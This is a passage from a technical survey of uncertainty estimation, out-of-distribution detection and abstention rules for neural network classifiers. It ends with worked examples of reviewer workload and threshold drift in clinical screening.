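The margin grows in proportion to t, so its ratio to the standard deviation falls to zero only if the variance grows faster than t². Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, obtain this faster growth by adding a Gaussian process to each logit. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Theirs has mean zero and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, as if the network had infinitely many extra ReLU units. They prove that the confidence then tends to 1/C for C classes. The added variance is negligible near the origin, where they assume the training data lie, so it barely affects familiar inputs. An engineer can add the Gaussian process to a trained network without retraining.

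For example, the extra term could raise the variance of the gap in the worked network from 2.5t² to 2.5t² + 0.1t³. The probability that the top class wins would then be 0.89 at t = 1, 0.88 at t = 5, 0.77 at t = 50 and 0.58 at t = 1,000. It gets close to one half only at distances too large for any image.

The added variance also depends only on the input's position, not on the training data. It is proportional to the average of |xᵢ|³ over the input's components. For images in the MNIST format, this is roughly the amount of ink, so a K and an 8 drawn with equally long strokes would get about the same extra variance. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the Gaussian process to the network's internal features, where it can adapt to the data.

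A density fitted to the training features is better than the variance at identifying unfamiliar inputs along a ray. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to treatments, relies on an earlier theorem about this density. In the last region the features also have the form αVx + a, so they move ever further from the training features and the density tends to zero. The theorem requires the rows of V to be linearly independent, which fails if, for example, one of the features no longer changes with the input.

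### Units that switch off

Variance can also vanish close to the data. Under linearization, a ReLU unit with a negative pre-activation contributes no variance, whether the uncertainty is in its input or its weights.

In the worked network, the input (−2, −2) gives incoming values of −4 and −2, so both hidden units are off. Both outputs and their linearized variances are therefore zero. If the network had fixed output biases of 1 and 0, the margin would be 1 with a variance of 0, and the pairwise probability would be 1. Treating the first-layer weights as uncertain too would leave the linearized variances at zero, because the outputs' derivatives with respect to those weights are also zero. Moment matching gives a small positive variance. With σ = 1, the second hidden unit has an output variance of 0.006, compared with about 1 when it is clearly active.

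More generally, if all last-layer weights are independent and have the same variance s², the variance of a logit is s² times the squared length of the feature vector, plus the variance of the bias. The variance therefore increases with the strength of the features' response to the image, and an unfamiliar image that activates few features gets a low variance. A rule that accepts inputs with low raw variance would accept such an image before it accepted many of the digits. Scores that include the margin are safer, because weak features usually produce a small margin unless the biases favour one class.

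### Between clusters of training data

Many methods for weight uncertainty, including IVON, assume that the weights are independent. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed that this assumption can rule out high variance between two groups of training examples. In a network with one hidden layer and fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is

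Var(f) = Σ Var(wᵢ)·hᵢ² + Var(b)

where hᵢ is the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its outgoing weight and b is the bias. As the input moves along a line, each hᵢ² is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, or the reverse. It is therefore convex, and so is the sum. A convex function cannot be low at two points and high between them.

This result covers Monte Carlo dropout when it does not drop the inputs, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of their variances. For independent Gaussian weights in both layers, Foong and colleagues proved a looser bound that holds only on certain lines. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, any point between them that is closer to the origin than both has a variance no greater than the sum of their variances.

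Correlated weights can avoid the problem by making the variance higher between two points than at either one. Suppose three hidden units output ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and their outgoing weights are always w, −2w and w. The network's output is then w at x = 0 and zero for x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, so uncertainty about w gives a positive variance at 0 and none at −1 or 1. If the three weights are instead independent with variance v, the variances at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, v and 5v.

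Foong and colleagues confirmed that the approximation causes the problem. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two clusters of points, using variational training with independent weights, Monte Carlo dropout, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that can follow the exact posterior closely. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a much higher variance between the clusters than at the data, while the other two methods gave about the same variance in both places.

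Deeper networks are more flexible. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match any continuous variance function on a bounded region as closely as desired. In their tests, however, training did not produce such solutions. Between the clusters, the standard deviation was often only about a tenth of the value from exact inference in an infinitely wide network, and extra layers did not help. Even when they started from weights chosen to give the right variance, training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

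*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more encouraging results. In its networks with three hidden layers of 100 units, variance was clearly higher between clusters, though lower than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Unlike Foong and colleagues, who kept the standard balance, it tested a range of weights for the prior relative to the data. Depth may therefore help, but only with tuning, which an engineer would have to do without seeing the unfamiliar inputs.

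This effect can make ranking inputs by variance worse than selecting them at random. Foong and colleagues selected 50 training examples for each model from a 14-dimensional dataset about ship engines, always taking the one with the highest variance. With exact inference in an infinitely wide network, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random selection. With variational training and one hidden layer, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random selection. None of the examples selected for the variational network came from the clusters closest to the centre of the data, because its variance was too low there.

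### The role of the prior

Exact inference does not guarantee high variance on unfamiliar inputs either. Consider two models that have each seen a single training example, at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.01. One is w·ReLU(x), where w has a prior variance of 1. The other is a Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It gives every function value a prior variance of 1 and makes two values at distance d correlated by exp(−d²/2). Applying Bayes' rule exactly gives these variances:

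| x | w·ReLU(x) | Gaussian process with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 (training example) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The first model's predictive variance is zero for every negative input, even though its training data included none, because its prior contains only functions that are zero there.

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning argue that whether variance is high on unfamiliar inputs depends on the kernel. With an RBF kernel, the variance starts out equally high everywhere and falls only near training examples, so it behaves like a constant minus an estimate of the data's density. The kernels that correspond to infinitely wide ReLU networks instead have a prior variance that differs from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between these kernels' covariances and any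 measure of distance.

They trained such a network, using exact inference, to separate two digits. Its variance was much higher for the most uncertain test digit than for the least uncertain picture of clothing. No variance threshold can therefore separate the digits from the clothing perfectly, but comparing these two extremes doesn't show how often a threshold would fail.

Low variance on unfamiliar inputs can also be justified. D'Angelo and Henning describe a case with only two possible functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule one out, there is no uncertainty about which function is correct, even where there are no data. Similarly, a prior that allows only periodic functions gives low variance far from the data. On periodic data, it had a squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalization and high variance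 on unfamiliar inputs can require opposite priors.

Calibration tests on familiar data rarely reveal a bad prior. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, explain why with a simple estimate of a class probability. If s of N examples belong to a class, the estimate is (s + α)/(N + 2α), where α is the strength of a prior that favours neither of two classes. With 900 examples out of 1,000, the estimate is 0.900 for α = 0, 0.899 for α = 1 and 0.892 for α = 10. With one example out of one, the same values of α give 1, 0.67 and 0.52. A test on familiar data, where examples are plentiful, would therefore barely distinguish these priors, even though their estimates differ widely where examples are scarce.

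Their experiments fit this explanation. They tested six methods on three synthetic datasets. Four were deep learning methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and two were other Bayesian methods. All six were reasonably well calibrated on familiar inputs, but none of the deep learning methods consistently gave higher uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

Changing the prior is one remedy. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations instead of ReLUs can behave much like the RBF process on small problems. Other methods adjust the prior over the weights to produce a desired prior over functions, but only on a set of inputs the engineer specifies in advance. D'Angelo and Henning also suggest generating inputs on which a model has low variance and checking whether they resemble the training data. This could reveal failures that a fixed collection of unfamiliar images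 would miss.

### Different inputs with the same features

An RBF process needs a meaningful distance between inputs, and pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images are. Shifting a digit sideways can change more pixels than turning a zero into a six. Deep kernel learning therefore applies the process to features a network computes from each image. This introduces another failure, feature collapse, in which the network maps a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same features. Any score computed from those features alone, such as a last-layer variance or a distance, is then the same for both inputs.

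van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, found that the training objective encourages this. It contains a penalty for complexity that becomes smaller as the features of the training examples move closer together. The network can reduce the penalty by squeezing the whole input space towards a line, and unfamiliar inputs then land on top of familiar ones.

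One remedy is to make the features roughly preserve distances. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their features must be between L₁d and L₂d apart, for fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂. Residual layers with spectral normalization approximate this. Each residual layer adds a function of its input to the input itself, and spectral normalization limits how much that function can stretch distances. If the function changes distances by at most half, the layer keeps at least half of the original distance. Over ten layers, this guarantees only about a thousandth of the original distance, so the formal protection in a deep network can be weak.

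In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, which is no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. Another method had an AUROC of 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

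A Gaussian process as the last layer is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs without suitable features. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues also tested deep kernel learning, which uses such a layer, on ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-100. It detected images of house numbers as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 63.1%, compared with 80.4% for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 78.8% for the plain softmax.

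The approximation used for the Gaussian process also affects the variance. SNGP, a popular method, replaces the process with a linear model on a fixed number of random features. With enough data, this model's variance shrinks everywhere, including where there are no data. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on points with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 points, but with a million it was as low as at the training points. Their model, DUE, summarizes the data with a small set of representative points, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high with both datasets.

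When feature collapse is suspected, changing the features is probably a better first step than treating the earlier layers as uncertain, which takes more computation. Including the earlier layers could help in principle, because two images with the same final features can differ in earlier layers, and the derivatives with respect to the earlier weights would then differ too. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists the neglect of this uncertainty as a limitation of last-layer methods. However, in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) found that linearizing in all the weights and linearizing in the last layer alone gave comparable uncertainty on regression, classification and language tasks. Their theory, which covers very wide networks with random weights, predicts an advantage for the full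 version only when there are far more training examples than units per layer, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training.

### Training on pseudo-inputs

Another approach is to train the network on inputs outside the data. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible.

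On MNIST, the stronger version raised the AUROC for pictures of clothing from 0.972 to 0.998, but for EMNIST letters it rose only from 0.883 to 0.912. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for the similar CIFAR-100 images fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. The method seems to help most with inputs that look nothing like the training data. It also cannot remove the problem along rays, because the trained network is still a ReLU network. The median factor needed to bring noise images back to 99.9% confidence was 45 on CIFAR-10, but about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST.

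Pseudo-inputs close to the data may be more useful than random noise. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) create pseudo-inputs by moving training examples step by step towards regions where data are sparse, then train the network's predicted variance at these points towards a chosen prior value. In a simple regression example, pseudo-inputs near the data were enough to correct the variance further away too. This training does not worsen the predictions, because the network learns them first.

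That separation is possible because one output of the network predicts the variance directly. Variance propagated from input noise instead depends only on how steep the logits are, so raising it at a pseudo-input would mean making the logits steeper there, which also changes the network's answers. Weight uncertainty allows more freedom, because the spread of the weights can change while their means stay fixed. Pequignot and colleagues use this freedom by fitting the distribution over functions rather than weights, which requires choosing inputs at which to compare the functions. They draw these inputs uniformly from their box around the training data. This is reasonable when an input consists of a few measurements, but for a 784-pixel image nearly every draw looks like static, and almost none resembles a letter.

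Segonne and colleagues' method avoids static by using an estimate of the data's density. They warn that a poor estimate can place pseudo-inputs in the wrong regions, although conservative estimates caused no clear harm in their experiments.

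## What the best possible abstention rule needs besides variance

Even if the variance were high on every unfamiliar input, the network would still need a way to weigh mistakes on letters against mistakes on smudged digits, which depends on how serious each kind is. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the best possible rule when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are known exactly. They never are in practice, but the rule shows which quantities a score should estimate.

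### The optimal score

Suppose a share π of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar source with density p_out(x), and the rest come from the training distribution, with density p_in(x). A correct answer costs nothing and a wrong answer to a familiar input costs 1. The other costs are

- ε₁ for rejecting a familiar input
- ε₂ for answering an unfamiliar input
- ε₃ for rejecting an unfamiliar input, which is lower than ε₂ but may be above zero because a person still has to look at it

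Let r(x) be the expected error, the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is familiar. For the best possible classifier, this is one minus the probability of the most likely class. At a given x, the expected costs of the two options are proportional to

- answering: (1 − π)·p_in(x)·r(x) + π·p_out(x)·ε₂
- rejecting: (1 − π)·p_in(x)·ε₁ + π·p_out(x)·ε₃

Rejecting is better when the first line exceeds the second. Dividing both by (1 − π)·p_in(x) and rearranging gives the rule: reject when

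r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃)·π/(1 − π)·g(x) > ε₁, with g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x)

The optimal score is therefore the expected error plus a constant times the density ratio g. Where p_in is zero, the ratio is infinite and the rule always rejects.

If there are no unfamiliar inputs, π is zero and only the expected error remains, which gives Chow's rule. If errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, only the density ratio remains. A threshold on this ratio is the best possible way to tell two known sources apart, but it does not measure ambiguity.

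An engineer who cannot quantify these costs can set limits instead. For example, they could minimize the error rate on familiar inputs while requiring the model to answer at least 80% of them and at most 10% of unfamiliar ones. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score still has the form r(x) + μ·g(x), where the limits determine μ and the threshold. This version does not require knowing π. Narasimhan and colleagues reach the same form by limiting the total share of rejected inputs.

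### A worked example

Narasimhan and colleagues write the rule with two constants, c_in for rejecting a familiar input and c_out for answering an unfamiliar one. Both constants already reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are. The rule rejects when

(1 − c_in − c_out)·(1 − top probability) + c_out·g(x) > c_in

With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, the left side is 0.7 times the expected error plus 0.2 times the density ratio:

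| Input | Top probability | Density ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 0.60 | 0 | 0.280 | reject |
| Clear digit | 0.99 | 0 | 0.007 | answer |
| Clear zero that could be an O | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.084 | answer |
| Clear digit shape, equally likely from either source | 0.99 | 1 | 0.207 | reject |

The rule rejects an input with a top probability of 0.99 when its ratio exceeds (0.1 − 0.007)/0.2, or about 0.47. The third row assumes that people draw zeros and O's identically, that a tenth of the digits are zeros and that one letter in 26 is an O. The ratio is then 10/26, or about 0.38, so the rule accepts the zeros along with the occasional misread O. If letters became twice as common relative to digits, the weight on the ratio would double, the limit would fall to about 0.23, and the rule would reject all of these zeros.

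### Why variance estimates neither term

A digit that people read as a 4 half the time and as a 9 the other half has an expected error r(x) of 0.5. If the training set contained millions of similar digits, the variance from weight uncertainty would be close to zero, but the expected error would still be 0.5. Variance from input noise measures how steeply the logits change with the input. This does not determine the expected error either, because a margin can be steep and still be far from zero. Scores that combine the variance with the margin, such as the averaged softmax in Calibrated Variance Propagation, come closer to estimating r(x).

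Propagated variance does not estimate the density ratio, because the ratio depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from. If the source changed from letters to pictures of clothing, g would change for almost every image, but the propagated variance would stay the same. At best, variance can stand in for the denominator, p_in, as it does with an RBF prior. Ranking by p_in alone matches ranking by g only if the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible images, which letters are not.

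### A case where no confidence threshold works

Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a case in which the maximum-softmax baseline cannot match the optimal rule. The training data cover only nine of ten classes, and the unfamiliar inputs come from the tenth. The nine known classes are equally likely for every input.

Suppose one image has a 1% chance of belonging to a tenth class and another has a 99% chance, with the nine known classes equally likely in each case. Each known class has a probability of 11% for the first image and 0.11% for the second. A classifier trained only on the nine known classes rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, giving each class 1/9 for both images. Any threshold on the classifier's output therefore accepts both images or rejects both, although the optimal rule would separate them under any ordinary penalties.

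Rescaling can also put inputs in the wrong order. An image with a 9% chance of being a 4, a 1% chance of being a 9 and a 90% chance of belonging to the tenth class has a top probability of 0.9 after rescaling. A familiar image with a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 9 gets only 0.6. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax does not solve the problem, because it contains no information about the tenth class either.

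### Combining two scores

If the optimal rule has two terms, each can be estimated with its own score. Xia and Bouganis (2022) took this approach in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* because of a problem with existing detectors. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and compared the top softmax probability with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Energy was better at separating all familiar images from unfamiliar ones from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but it did so by giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. The AUROC for telling misclassified familiar images from correctly classified ones was 82.1% for energy and 90.4% for softmax, so energy was the worse score for deciding when to abstain.

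Their method, SIRC, keeps the top softmax probability p as its main score and adds a second score s that tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. One choice for s is the summed size of the network's last features. Another is the residual score, based on how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. With the sign reversed to make it an uncertainty score, SIRC is

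(1 − p)·(1 + exp((a − s)/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of s on familiar data, and a is three standard deviations below the mean of s. The second factor is 1.05 for an input with an average s, so softmax almost completely determines the ranking. The factor is 21 when s is six standard deviations below the mean, so an input with that s and a top probability of 0.99 ranks about the same as an input with an average s and a top probability of 0.80.

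SIRC reduced the AUROC for misclassifications by less than 0.2 percentage points. When Xia and Bouganis used softmax entropy as the main score and the residual as the second, the average AUROC for unfamiliar images rose from 91.8% to 93.4%. A bad second score also did little harm. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual had an AUROC of 38%, worse than guessing, but adding it to the entropy lowered the AUROC only from 96.9% to 96.7%.

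SIRC multiplies its two scores, while the optimal rule adds its two terms. If the top probability is 1, SIRC's uncertainty is zero however unfamiliar the input looks. SIRC could therefore accept a confidently misread K that the optimal rule would reject.

Narasimhan and colleagues' plug-in estimator instead inserts existing scores into the optimal rule. They tested it on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and measured the area under a risk–coverage curve, where smaller is better. In this measure, answering on an unfamiliar image counts three times as much as misclassifying a familiar one. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the area was 0.318 for softmax, 0.270 for SIRC with the residual score and 0.204 for the plug-in estimator with the same score. With textures as the unfamiliar data, the order reversed, with areas of 0.350 for softmax,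 0.355 for SIRC and 0.461 for the plug-in estimator.

Results on ImageNet were also mixed. The plug-in estimator with the residual score was the best method on five of eight unfamiliar datasets but worse than plain softmax on the other three. With the feature-size score, it was worse than softmax on all eight. The optimal formula guarantees the best decisions only when both terms have their true values. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the method's performance depends on how accurately it estimates the density ratio, and that SIRC often does better when the estimate is poor.

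### Measuring both abilities together

Franc and colleagues argue that the usual metrics measure only part of what a good rule must do. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs does not count errors on familiar ones. Another common metric, OSCR, is the area under the curve that plots accuracy on answered familiar inputs against the share of unfamiliar inputs answered. OSCR does not depend on how many familiar inputs the model rejects.

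One proposed metric sets a minimum share of familiar inputs that a method must answer and a maximum share of unfamiliar inputs that it may answer. The metric is the lowest error rate the method can reach on the familiar inputs it answers while staying within both limits. A method that cannot stay within them is counted as unable to meet the requirements. A second version replaces the limit on unfamiliar inputs with a minimum share of familiar inputs among all those answered.

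A synthetic example shows how the older metrics can conflict. Familiar inputs are single numbers from three classes centred at −1, 1 and 3, and unfamiliar inputs cluster tightly around 3. All the methods use the same optimal classifier and the exact values of r and g, but combine these values differently. The limits in the last column require answering at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones.

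| Method | Score | AUROC | OSCR | Error rate within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | g only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| B | r + 0.2g | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| C | r only | 0.76 | 0.86 | unable |
| D | r + μg, best μ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

AUROC ranks the first three methods A, B, C, while OSCR ranks them C, B, A. Method C cannot meet the limits because the unfamiliar inputs lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier's confidence is about 91%.

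Method D is what Franc and colleagues call a double-score method, which uses one score to detect misclassifications and another to detect unfamiliar inputs, and tunes μ. On real images, they combined the top softmax probability with existing detectors such as the distance to the nearest training features. With MNIST digits and notMNIST letters, softmax had an AUROC of 0.936 and an OSCR of 0.996, the distance had 0.976 and 0.991, and the combination matched the better value on each metric.

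This comparison favours the combination, because μ can change along each curve and can be set so that almost only one score counts. The practical gain was sometimes tiny. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the error rate within the limits was 0.652% for the combination and 0.665% for the distance alone, a difference of about one photograph in 8,000. A detector called ReAct had a higher AUROC than the combinations for telling digits from clothing.

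### Learning the density ratio from unlabelled inputs

An engineer can estimate the ratio much better with examples from the unfamiliar source. These do not need labels. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, suggest recording the inputs that a deployed classifier receives, which are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. If a share q of the mixture is unfamiliar, its density relative to the training distribution is

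p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = q·g(x) + (1 − q)

Solving for g gives (p_mix/p_in − 1 + q)/q. For example, if half the recorded inputs are unfamiliar and an image is three times as likely in the mixture as in the training data, its density ratio g is 5.

Their method, POSCOD, trains a second classifier to tell recorded inputs from training inputs and converts its probabilities into p_mix/p_in. It must also estimate q. An image that the unfamiliar source never produces can still appear among the recorded inputs, so the probability that it came from the training set is always below 1. With equally large samples and q = 0.5, that probability is at most 2/3. POSCOD learns this maximum along with the classifier and calculates q from it.

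Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with an ImageNet classifier and five unfamiliar datasets. For each share of familiar images the classifier answered, they averaged its error rate on those images and the share of unfamiliar images it answered. The table gives the area under the resulting curve in percent, and lower is better. The last three rows use the same learned ratio.

| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
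|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Density ratio | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC with the ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Expected error plus the ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The ratio alone is worse than softmax on four of the five datasets, while adding the two terms roughly halves the area on all five. But POSCOD trained on unfamiliar images from the same datasets as the test images, an advantage that ordinary detectors lack. When Franc and colleagues replaced the learned ratio with ordinary detector scores, SIRC sometimes beat the linear rule. Most of the improvement therefore seems to require both the linear rule and unfamiliar training images from the test datasets.

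Narasimhan and colleagues also trained an estimator on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. It was the best method on five of seven datasets when the unfamiliar training and test images came from the same dataset, but in only three of ten comparisons when they came from different datasets. In the other seven comparisons, a plug-in estimator trained without unfamiliar images was best.

### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

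Suppose a network receives a 7 with a crossbar, and none of its training digits had one. The mark could be a rare way of writing a familiar digit or a symbol from another script. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector trained only on them makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility theorems for this kind of problem. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, approaches the best achievable performance for every pair of sources under consideration. Detection is not learnable in general when the familiar and unfamiliar sources can overlap, as zeros and O's do. Even when they do not overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet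 this condition, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images in the MNIST format.

Franc and colleagues extend the result from detection to abstention. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can reliably approach the optimal combination of classifier and selection function, unless there is only one selection function to choose from.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, look for assumptions that make detection learnable. They show that a lack of overlap between the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even if the amount of data required can vary with the pair of sources. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every possible familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of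 a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real detectors may work because benchmark datasets have helpful properties of this kind. In pixel space, though, covering every way of writing a digit could take an enormous number of examples, and in feature space, feature collapse can remove the required gap.

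### Whether common detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no small change can repair detectors built on classifiers. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

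Li, Lu and colleagues support this with several tests. On 14 ImageNet classifiers, logit-based thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to learn features that separate cats from dogs, and a feature distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To find the best detection the features could support, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images together. Even with the largest pretrained network, its AUROC on a hard dataset was below 95%, and ordinary detectors did worse.

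They object that weight uncertainty vanishes with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In a test with a Laplace approximation of the last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. This need not happen with realistic amounts of data, and more data improved detection in Raina and Schmah's MNIST tests. But the argument shows that even a perfect measure of weight uncertainty would not be a perfect detector.

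Modelling the density of familiar data does not fully solve the problem either. In one of their examples, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is exp(2x − 2), which is about 55 at x = 3 and 0.0003 at x = −3. The familiar density is the same at both points, so a detector based on that density alone would treat them the same.

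Part of this critique does not apply to abstention. Li, Lu and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags an ambiguous familiar image as unfamiliar, but Xia and Bouganis point out that rejecting such an image does little harm if the classifier would have misclassified it anyway. The other failure, high confidence on an unfamiliar image, is just as harmful for abstention as for detection.

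Adding an "anything else" class during training helps only if its examples resemble the inputs that arrive later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Training a network to be uncertain on a large set of outliers also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on inputs that had changed in style or quality. A good classifier should answer these inputs because they still have a correct label.

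Later work partly supports the critique. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's unfamiliar set mistakenly included a class from the training data, which explained some of the poor results. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still found a gap between detectors given only familiar data and those also given unfamiliar examples. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks. As accuracy on familiar images increased, average detection first improved and then worsened, and each method's performance depended strongly on how the network had been trained.

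*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of brain activity and checked whether rejecting the flagged recordings prevented errors in two clinical prediction tasks. Only generative methods, which model the recordings themselves, protected against model failure. This supports the case against classifier-based detectors but is more encouraging about generative methods than Li, Lu and colleagues are. A model of the familiar data does not estimate the density ratio, but it may work well enough when unfamiliar recordings are unlikely under it.

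## Using abstention in safety-critical systems

Suppose a hospital uses a network to read chest X-rays, and an image arrives from a new scanner. The network returns a prediction and an uncertainty score. If the score is above the threshold, the hospital's software withholds the prediction and queues the image for a radiologist.

Every step can fail. Resizing may remove the feature that made the image unusual. The score may be low even when the image is unlike any in the training data. A threshold that suited last year's scanner may not suit this year's. The queue may grow faster than the radiologist can clear it, or the radiologist may take the missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

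### Thresholds that go out of date

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold that failed on new data. The researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London without affecting anyone's care. The threshold determined which women to recall for further tests, but a threshold for abstaining can fail in the same way.

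The team had set the threshold using images from 2016. In 2023, the system recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team chose a stricter threshold, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers recalled 4.7% at both services.

The system still ranked the images well, with an AUROC for cancer of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. But the older data contained a warning. The system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

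An engineer can monitor the rejection rate of an abstention rule in the same way, without labels. Monitoring errors is much slower when the condition is rare. In the London test, screening found cancer in only 73 of 9,266 women, and Kelly and colleagues note that large weekly variations made drift hard to detect. However, the rejection rate reveals only changes that affect the score. If the score is low on a new kind of input, the rate stays the same or falls.

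### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a rule that rejects 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones rejects 80 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones. Only 14% of the 575 rejected inputs are unfamiliar. The model still answers the remaining 20 unfamiliar inputs.

The same rule looks very different when unfamiliar inputs are common:

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Rejections per 10,000 | Share of rejections that are unfamiliar | Unfamiliar inputs answered |
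|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 508 | 1.6% | 2 |
| 1% | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 64% | 200 |
| 50% | 4,250 | 94% | 1,000 |

In general, if a share π of the inputs is unfamiliar and the rule rejects a share d of those and a share a of the familiar ones, the share of rejections that are unfamiliar is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Two systems with the same AUROC can therefore create very different workloads for their reviewers if they receive different shares of unfamiliar inputs. The test with equal numbers of digits and letters corresponds to the last row.

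Some of the 495 rejections of familiar inputs also prevent errors. If the model misclassifies 2% of familiar inputs and the rule rejects half of those, it prevents 99 errors on familiar inputs as well as 80 on unfamiliar ones. About 31% of all rejections then prevent an error. The reviewer would still agree with the withheld prediction in more than two thirds of rejected cases, and might start to check them less carefully.

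Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar (π = 1%) and the rule rejects 80% of them. For half of all rejections to be of unfamiliar inputs, the rule could reject only 0.8% of familiar ones. Loosening the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also answer more unfamiliar inputs.

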